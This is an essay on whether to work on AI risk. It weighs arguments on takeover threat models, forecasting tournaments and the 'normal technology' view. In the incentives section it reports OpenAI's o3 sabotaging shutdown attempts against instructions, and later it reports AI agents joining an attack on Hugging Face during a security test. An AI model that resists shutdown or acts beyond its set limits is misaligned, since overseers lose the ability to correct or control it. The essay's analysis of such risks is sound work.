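# Reasons to be wary of working on AI risk

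## What is the case for working on AI risk, and which parts of it are doubted?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Its gravest form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens. AI risk work is technical research, policy work and recruitment meant to make such a catastrophe less likely.

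Much of the technical research concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Some researchers train models on human feedback or written rules. Others try to interpret a network's internal computations, test what models can and will do, or build monitoring and shutdown systems that would work even if a model had bad goals. Policy workers draft company safety rules, technical standards, liability law, controls on computing power and international agreements. People in both areas work at AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in university groups, at charities, and in state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. The estimate is based largely on team pages and published output, so it may miss company staff who do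 safety work part of the time.

The field was once far smaller, and the wider profession did not share its worries. In 2009 the main American society for AI research convened a panel on the subject's long-term future. The panel was sceptical both of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever better computers, and of any large-scale loss of control (Yampolskiy, 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). One reader of McAleese's figures, who was around in 2015, recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research then. Growth sped up from about 2020. In 2023, according to *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, more than 1,000 scientists and executives signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for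 catastrophic harm in the Bletchley Declaration. Prominent critics remained, including Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, who called worries about extinction "preposterous". By February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, over 30 countries and international organisations had nominated advisers to it, and 12 companies had issued or updated safety frameworks in the previous year. The report opens with a dilemma that arises only for governments that already take the danger seriously. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave their people exposed.

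### The standard case

The argument for working on AI risk is that the stakes are very large, the risk is real, few people work on it, and more work would help. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a detailed version.

The argument that the stakes are high depends on the loss of control being permanent. If humanity lost control to far more capable AI systems, it could not expect to regain it, so the loss would affect everyone now alive and include whatever their descendants might have had.

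The second step rests on reasoning about incentives. Companies want systems that can carry out long, complex plans, because such systems could do the work of engineers, scientists and managers. A system that pursues almost any long-term goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goals and gather resources, since all three help it achieve that goal. Developers cannot yet reliably control which goals a system ends up with, and competition pushes them to release it anyway. Experiments offer some support for this reasoning. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when explicitly instructed to allow them. 80,000 Hours calls the incidents to date relatively minor and the overall argument strong but not decisive. Some risks also don't depend on systems having their own goals. A person could use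 an obedient system to design a pathogen, or a small group could use one to seize power.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers for the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and their answers ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%. In a forecasting tournament the following year, AI experts gave a 3% chance on average that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave 0.38%. The median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. No one can check these numbers against a record of past cases. But the case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on a high estimate, because even a 1% chance of losing everything is worth a great deal of effort to reduce, provided that the effort does reduce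 it.

The usual evidence that few people work on AI risk is a comparison. 80,000 Hours thinks McAleese's figure is too low and guesses that a few thousand people do this work, which is about as many as work for a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy.

In support of the last step, 80,000 Hours lists about two dozen lines of technical and policy work and says it is optimistic about them, but the list doesn't measure how much risk any of them removes. Most researchers in the 2023 survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and some people in the field believe that only halting AI development would be enough.

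### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Advocates usually arrange these steps in a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving devised for comparing causes of all sorts. *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the problem. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem already receives. *Tractability* is how much of the problem an extra unit of effort removes. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* each becomes a ratio:

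- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness matters because returns diminish as the first people to enter a field take the best opportunities. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, a newcomer to a field of 1,000 people achieves ten times what they would in an otherwise identical field of 10,000.

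An example with invented numbers shows how the framework works. Suppose that solving the problem completely would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of the problem. The second thousand people would then lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point in total, or one chance in a million each. With about eight billion people alive, each newcomer would avert 8,000 expected deaths (an average weighted by probability), not counting future generations. Estimates this large help explain why the argument moves people to change careers.

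A weak point in the argument is tractability, the share of the problem that would be solved by doubling the number of people working on it. One can count the people in a field to within a factor of three or so, but tractability is a guess about the future, and 80,000 Hours' scale for scoring it runs from 0.01% to 100%. Using 0.01% instead of 1% in the example reduces the 8,000 lives to 80. The organization says tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, and advises readers to use the totals only to rank problems against one another.

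The count of workers can mislead too. It covers only people who set out to solve the problem, yet much of the progress may come from people with other aims. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products do as they are told, and a good part of alignment may get done that way. The framework allows for this by rating tractability lower, because extra deliberate effort achieves less where others have already tried the promising approaches for their own reasons. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that the useful figure is the effort going into a particular solution, since even a crowded field can contain neglected ones. A person choosing a job chooses a particular piece of work, and its value may be far from the average for the field.

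Deciding whether to work on a problem requires two more ideas. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. A researcher who publishes a result a month before a rival has only made it available a month sooner, however important the result is. *Opportunity cost* is the good that the same people and money would have done in their best alternative use. It depends heavily on who is choosing, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median.

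### Doubting the danger and doubting the work

Many well-known objections to AI risk work are doubts about the danger itself, which is the second step of the standard case. Their proponents hold that machines as capable as people are impossible or centuries away, that future AI will be a tool with no goals of its own, or that ordinary training will remove any tendency to seek power. If they are right, the work has little point, however well directed it is.

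Someone can fully accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt that they should work on the problem. The discussion thread *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk?* opens with the example of a gifted biologist. Even if AI is the greatest threat to humanity and engineered disease the next greatest, she may do more good working on disease, because she would be excellent at that and mediocre at AI. Other people who accept the risk decline the work because they think that no one knows how to make progress, that it is too early to try, or that trying will speed up AI development. Yampolskiy uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts that the risk is real but doubts that safe AI is achievable in practice, or even in theory.

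People's estimates of the danger from AI don't determine whether they think work on reducing it is worthwhile. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI will be easy to control, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. 80,000 Hours replies that anyone facing a 1% chance of a plane crash would want people working to make the plane safer. The analogy is persuasive because engineers know how to make planes safer. If they didn't, a passenger might reasonably prefer that they spend the time on something else. And someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may see no point in the work at all.

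80,000 Hours argues that the stakes are so high that many more people should work on AI risk even if success is unlikely, and that only someone who thought the risk extremely hard to reduce should conclude otherwise. This is a fair reply to people who accept the danger but think the work will probably fail. It does not answer the objections that someone else would have done the work anyway or that the work does damage, and high stakes make any damage worse.

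### The value of a piece of work as a chain

The doubts are easier to keep apart when each has a place in one formula. The net value of a piece of AI risk work is roughly

value = P × A × R × C × S − H − B

where P is the chance that the problem is real and still open when the work bears fruit, A the chance that the work is aimed at the right part of it, R the share of the risk it then removes, C the chance that nobody else would have done it, and S the stakes. H is any harm the work does, and B is the value of the best alternative.

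Suppose a project would do 100 units of good if everything went as its backers hoped. There is an even chance that the problem is real and still open, and an even chance that the project is aimed correctly. The project removes half as much risk as hoped, and there is an even chance that someone else would have done it anyway. These four halvings reduce its expected value to 6.25 units. But "real and still open" combines two questions, and giving each an even chance lowers the value to about 3.1 units, a loss of some 97%. A sympathetic observer might give any one of these answers. If the same staff could have done a sure 4 units of good elsewhere, the project is the better choice after four halvings but not after five.

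Each published doubt about the work bears mainly on one of the terms.

| Term | Questions that bear on it |
|---|---|
| P: the problem is real and still open | Are the arguments strong enough to direct careers and money? Can anyone forecast AI well enough to plan around it? |
| A: the work is aimed at the right part | Has early work on the dangers of other technologies paid off? Did early AI safety work miss its target? |
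| R: the share of the risk removed | Is the problem one that more effort can solve? |
| C: nobody else would have done it | Will AI systems soon do this research better than people can now? |
| S: the stakes | If nobody can foresee the long-run effects, is there any reason to act? |
| H: harm done | Can work on AI risk make things worse? |
| B: the best alternative | Would the same effort be worth more later? What else could the same people and money do? |

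A critic can abuse this arithmetic by splitting any plan into enough steps, each with a probability of one half, to make it look hopeless. The factors are also not independent, so each must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones came out well. For instance, the chance that the work is well aimed should be estimated assuming that the problem is real. A campaign against factory farming or a programme of vaccine research may also be badly aimed or redundant, so it is unfair to discount only the AI project or only its rival.

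Doubts about P, A, R and C can shrink the product but not make it negative, so advocates can answer many of them by pointing to the size of S. H and B are subtracted from the product, so they can take the total below zero. R is minute for any one person and S is enormous, so the benefit is a very small reduction in the chance of a very large loss, and an equally small increase in that chance is enough to cancel it. A researcher who lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, but raises it by two in a million through some side effect, has left the world worse off.

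## Are the arguments strong enough to direct careers and money?

Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early and careful statement of this doubt in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). It was a talk at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many in the audience were changing careers to enter his field, and he thought they should first check whether the published arguments justified the change.

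Garfinkel began with an argument that many people find persuasive on first hearing: effects that carry on into future generations matter most, technology will probably make the future very different from the present, and AI looks likely to change it more than most other technologies. On this view, working on AI is therefore a good way to shape the future. Garfinkel accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to name anything one person could have done early in their development that would foreseeably have made today's world better. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well would have been right that it was important, but there would have been very little he could do to help.

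The Englishman lacked *leverage*, the ability to change an outcome lastingly and in a foreseeable direction. In the formula for the value of a piece of work, the stakes (S) can be enormous while the share of the risk that the work removes (R) is close to zero.

Garfinkel gave a reason for this in a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. When one way of using a technology outcompetes the others, it tends to spread regardless of what anyone intends. Farming states could take land from hunter-gatherers, and countries that chose not to industrialise became easier to colonise. Someone in 10,000 BC who foresaw empires and autocracy could have prevented them only by getting everyone to give up intensive farming for good, because a ban that broke down after 5,000 years would only have delayed them.

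The comparison is weaker if AI arrives abruptly. A reader made this point to Garfinkel in a 2020 online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. The reader argued that if the first system with human-level general abilities soon became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have had a huge effect on the future. Garfinkel had allowed for something similar in 2018, saying that people might eventually hand so much over to machines that they could not take it back. He didn't expect this to happen soon, and he doubted that anyone alive today could do much about it if the handover took a thousand years.

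### Three concrete cases and their gaps

Garfinkel then looked at three more specific reasons for working on AI.

AI might make war between great powers more likely. A rising country might overtake a leading one, or new weapons might favour attack over defence or let a conflict escalate by accident. Garfinkel found these worries plausible, but so few people had studied them that he couldn't say whether AI would be destabilising at all. He admitted it sounded callous, but added that even a mid-sized war might make little difference to the distant future.

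Some people worry about lock-in, meaning that a decision about the design or governance of AI might settle matters for centuries. They cite the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War. Garfinkel replied that few arrangements last for hundreds of years, with the major religions being the most prominent exceptions. People can even more rarely tell in advance which arrangement would be good to keep, because the world will change so much.

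The argument about accidents had first drawn Garfinkel to the subject. It rested mainly on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and on essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their standard scenario, one system leaps far ahead of all other systems and people, someone gives it a simple goal such as making paperclips, and it pursues that goal with disastrous results. Garfinkel could not see how to map this onto machine learning. Nobody had shown that such a leap was likely. Developers usually shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, rather than building a capable system and then giving it a goal. The scenario also depends on human preferences being too subtle to write down, yet engineers had already trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters.

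None of this led him to advise against the work. He knew of no cause that offered much assurance of improving the long-run future. He could at least make a minimum estimate of the risk from nuclear war, because one has nearly happened before and he thought it hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. He could not find a similar minimum for AI. But he saw plausible ways for AI risk work to have a lasting effect, and he thought that fewer than 100 people were doing it with the very long term in view. He was unsure how large a share of the movement's resources it should get. That question is harder for individuals, because few can spend just 5% of a career on AI risk, whereas a grantmaker can give it 5% of its money, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) roughly did then.

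Garfinkel became more sceptical of the accident case over the next two years. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he discussed the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a fully general intelligence appears suddenly in a world that has seen nothing like it. He argued that people are less likely to be caught off guard if AI becomes general gradually. He wrote afterwards that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities. When he later reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, his answers implied a 0.4% chance of existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he argued that present work has a better chance of making a difference to accident risk than to most of AI's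 other long-run effects, because competition may determine those whatever anyone does, while a catastrophic loss of control might or might not happen.

### Weak feedback and justification drift

Garfinkel also worried about how a community would discover that it had made a mistake. People who work to influence the far future cannot see their results. AI researchers who thought the arguments were wrong rarely took the time to explain why in detail, and other doubters were afraid of sounding ignorant. AI was also fun to talk about and had become part of the community's culture, so people could stay enthusiastic about it even after the reasons for focusing on it no longer held.

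He called the warning sign *justification drift*, which happens when a community's interest in a cause stays constant while its reasons change. When asked whether he had seen any, he gave himself as an example. He had come to AI because of accidents and now gave more weight to instability. He had also met technical researchers who had stopped believing in a single massive leap but were as worried as before.

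A change in people's arguments can be innocent, because those who study a problem for years ought to find better ones. One useful check is whether their confidence fell when the original argument weakened, and by Garfinkel's account it did. He recalled in 2020 that over the previous three years people had come to expect slower and smoother progress, and that their concerns had become more varied. But another participant in the discussion remembered few people changing their minds, and thought that newcomers with different views had shifted the average. If he was right, rationalisation isn't needed to explain why the community's reasons changed.

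Garfinkel still found the timing puzzling, because critics could have published many of the arguments against a sudden leap a decade earlier, and some, such as Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, did. He concluded that the community had either been too slow to take these arguments seriously or was now wrong to accept them, and he partly blamed excessive deference. The participant who disputed his memory agreed about the deference, and described people around him worrying about a rumour that unnamed OpenAI staff expected advanced AI soon. But Garfinkel thought the money might have been well spent, because so few people worked on AI risk in 2017 that even overconfident believers might not have overfunded it.

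### Long arguments with imprecise concepts

The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a related concern in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He thought the risk was important but objected to very high estimates of it, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly on the grounds that they rest on long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts.

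Arguments about AI rely on words such as "goal", "agent" and "power", which can change meaning between steps. Mathematicians can trust a proof of a hundred steps because each term keeps one exact meaning. Early in an argument about AI, a system might have a "goal" only in the sense that its behaviour tends to produce some result. A later step might need the system to have a goal it would plan to protect from its developers. If the weaker kind of goal never develops into the stronger kind, the argument fails, but a reader can easily miss this because the word is the same. The more places a word could change meaning like this, the less a reader should trust the conclusion.

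Carlsmith has conceded part of the point. In an exchange with Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he put some probability on the whole picture of AI systems as rational agents being "misguided somehow" (quoted in Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). But if the concept of a "goal" is too vague to support a confident forecast of catastrophe, it can't support a confident forecast of safety either. Someone who discounts both forecasts is left with what they believed beforehand, which varies a great deal from person to person.

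### One chain or many routes?

Carlsmith's estimate rests on six premises. The table gives his 2021 probabilities beside the median answers of 21 superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform people at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
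| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| They go on to disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Soares thought the original 5% was far too low and blamed it partly on what he called the multi-stage fallacy, the tendency of an argument to look less likely once someone divides it into steps. One cause is that forecasters are reluctant to give extreme answers. If each of six steps has a 95% chance, given the ones before, the true product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who says 80% every time will arrive at 26%. A reader commenting on *Reviews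 of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that this happens even with trivial steps. If ten conditions are all practically sure to hold, a forecaster who says 99% for each will put the chance of all ten at only about 90%.

Forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier steps came true. The fourth premise is about a world that already has highly capable AI, strong incentives to use it and no easy way to align it. Someone who pictures the present world will give too low a probability. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. That gap suggests this mistake but doesn't establish it, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

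An appendix to Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* condenses the argument into three premises. Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. In the report, Carlsmith defended dividing the argument into more premises on the grounds that an undivided claim can hide how many things must all be true. People who hear a vivid story tend to judge it as a single event and overlook everything it requires.

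Another complaint is that one chain covers only one route to disaster. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply to the 2018 talk, describes the case for existential risk as "highly disjunctive", meaning any one of several arguments would be enough. Carlsmith and Soares discussed some routes that the six premises leave out. Developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. People might also get alignment wrong even if it turns out to be easy. The total risk is the sum over all such routes, less any overlap, so if the probabilities in one chain are right, their product is a minimum.

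Soares would rather list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, but that framing has the opposite bias. If survival needs six things and each has a 90% chance, humanity has only a 53% chance of surviving, and a pessimist can lower that estimate by adding more conditions.

Dividing the argument into steps helps to show where people disagree, though neither framing can settle how large the risk is. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They thought people were likely to build dangerous systems but would probably contain the damage. The lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, 0.00002%, came from the philosopher David Thorstad and depends heavily on two of his answers, 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for disempowerment. The estimates for individual steps are more useful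 than the totals to someone choosing a career. A person who thinks everything depends on whether people correct early failures has more reason to work on monitoring and incident response than on the theory of machine goals.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have given the fullest recent argument that people will have time to correct failures by ordinary means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive gradually. They also class important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal.

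Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is how earlier technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people adopt the products, and institutions slowly reorganise around them. In slides on the paper, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. These stages move at different speeds, so a model's higher test score does not show that anyone has a more useful product. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, because organisations and regulators there demand proof that a system is safe. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

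Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can use AI to increase their own. In their view, a system could cause a catastrophe by misinterpreting a goal only if someone had given it great power before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. They don't rule this out, but they consider it speculative. They argue that governments should concentrate on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, for example by collecting incident reports and strengthening defences against cyberattacks, whoever carries them out. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would create single points of failure.

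Much of that programme is AI risk work, so someone persuaded by the essay would have more reason to change jobs within the field than to leave it.

The best-known reply is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the writer Scott Alexander, and *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes many of the same points with another year of evidence. Alexander argues that individuals adopt AI without waiting for institutions. A doctor or lawyer, for example, can consult a chatbot before their employer has a policy on it. The more important objection is that AI companies can use their systems to speed up AI research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. If that works well enough, very capable systems could exist long before the rest of the economy has adapted to weaker ones, and slow adoption elsewhere would not protect anyone.

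So the disagreement is largely about whether the early stages can run far ahead of the later ones, which is hard to resolve by looking at any single model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position as a worldview and observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. They warned that the many readers who came to agree with their earlier essay after being disappointed by GPT-5 might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model should not be enough to make anyone abandon the essay's view.

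Other sceptics, such as Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), complain that writers on artificial general intelligence treat it as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions. That is a fair criticism of forecasts that go straight from a capable machine to a transformed society. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's argument, which treats disempowerment as a separate step and gives it a probability well below one.

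### Bias among believers and sceptics

Sempere's other main worry was selection. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no comparable community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. Jobs add to the effect, because people who find the case weak seldom apply to work on AI risk, and those who do the work acquire salaries, friends and reputations that depend on it. Agreement among AI safety researchers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

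But some of the field's behaviour counts against motivated reasoning as the whole explanation. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and had committed large sums to AI risk, yet it solicited critical reviews of his report and paid for the superforecasters' assessment, in which they estimated the risk at a fifth of his figure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Dylan Matthews both began as critics of the cause and changed their minds.

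Sceptics have motives too. Many AI researchers earn their living by making systems more capable, and a public that thought those systems might kill everyone would demand restrictions. Wishful thinking may also play a part. *AI is not normal technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, and includes its own author among them. Some prominent sceptics have also argued carelessly. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel took this to mean that the danger was too far off to matter, and found it uncompelling because nobody can be confident about when advanced AI will arrive.

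According to *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, there were no good critics because people like Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments too obviously wrong to deserve a detailed answer. The comments beneath it suggest that believers were partly responsible. One commenter had stopped paying much attention to critics because they didn't seem to know the basic arguments. Another, who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces, was frustrated that it was so hard to get a response to them. A third asked when a lack of good critics becomes evidence that a claim is true. He was told that it depends on how many people have examined the claim. Someone would have noticed if two and two did not make four, because everyone uses arithmetic, but few people had examined the case for AI risk closely, so its flaws could easily have gone unnoticed.

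Someone's motive doesn't show that they are wrong, but it does make statements against their own interests more informative than the rest. Garfinkel's 0.4% estimate is an example, since he was running an AI governance centre within a few years of giving it.

### Which gaps remain in 2026?

Garfinkel complained about a shortage of written arguments, but that shortage has largely ended. Carlsmith set out the case for accident risk step by step, without assuming a sudden leap by a single system. A dozen reviewers published their objections, and Narayanan and Kapoor have written the kind of sustained criticism that did not exist in 2018.

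Researchers also have more to observe than when Garfinkel had only toy scenarios to assess. In August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on a real case in which about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Incidents like this give researchers some of the feedback they used to lack. They show that capable systems can act outside the limits set for them, but the claim that such failures could become permanent still rests on argument.

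The other two cases have advanced less. Garfinkel said in the later interview that scholars still disagreed about whether new military technology or the rise of a rival power makes war more likely, and that they can draw few confident conclusions about cause and effect from history. The lock-in case still has the same gap, because nobody can observe today whether an arrangement will last for centuries.

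One of his reasons for optimism has weakened. In 2018 he counted fewer than 100 people in the field, and McAleese estimated about 1,100 for 2025. The two counts don't cover exactly the same work, but if returns are logarithmic, a newcomer now achieves less than a tenth as much as one did in 2018, other things being equal. Anyone who joined because the field was small would now have to think the danger more than ten times as likely, or the work more than ten times as effective, for joining to be as good a choice.

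## Can AI be forecast well enough to plan around?

The arrival date of advanced AI partly determines whether a problem will still be open when work on it is finished. A student who starts a doctorate on alignment in 2026 will probably finish around 2031. If transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, arrives in 2029, the thesis comes too late. If it arrives in 2070, the thesis may concern a kind of system that nobody uses any more. Some people who accept the danger choose not to work on it because they think nobody can predict when transformative AI will arrive.

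Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases. Nobody has ever built a machine that outperforms people at everything, so any comparison with past cases is loose. Someone who predicts an event in 2060 may also wait decades for feedback. Definitions also shift. In 2024 Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), agreed with the forecast but thought this definition made it almost useless for policy.

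Some forecasts about AI are much easier to check than others. A forecast of a capability, such as a score on a named test by a given year, can usually be checked within a few years, though some take longer. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, some with horizons of more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). A forecast of a date, such as the year in which AI can do any desk job, is harder to check because people may not agree that the event has happened.

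Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to check. Nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction if it came true, and survival is only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.4%, humanity's survival would favour the second person by a factor of only about 1.03.

### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like the amateurs', and much like older predictions that had already failed.

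This record is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it is little evidence that AI is far off, because guesses would have produced the same pattern whenever AI was going to arrive. The false alarms do affect how people read new evidence, though. Peter McCluskey, a forecaster who took part in a large tournament in 2022, found that many of the other participants saw recent progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before.

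### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly guessing what other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

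Hadshar and the institute reported these median forecasts for AI. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
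| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Disagreement about dates explains only part of the gap. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which they defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

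The organisers hoped debate would bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months, neither side had changed the other's views much. They suggest that when people don't expect to be proved wrong soon, they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

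Participants gave more mundane reasons. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few points of real disagreement. Another participant, commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and a more sceptical participant, in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, thought that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of it. A better debate might therefore have changed more minds. The institute later ran a follow-up exercise on AI and found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

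The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out. A reader suggested that experts who volunteer for months of argument about the end of the world, and don't drop out, may be unusually open to strange ideas. If so, their 3% estimate is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

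How the question was asked may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among superforecasters and experts, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their forecasts greatly.

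Some onlookers changed their estimates more than the participants did. Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%, and said he would have lowered it further if McCluskey's account of the arguments had been more impressive. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. But when the institute asked a few of its own forecasters again in May 2023, most kept their old answers.

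### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
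| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups, especially the superforecasters, expected slower AI progress than actually occurred. This wasn't because they underrate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and their median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

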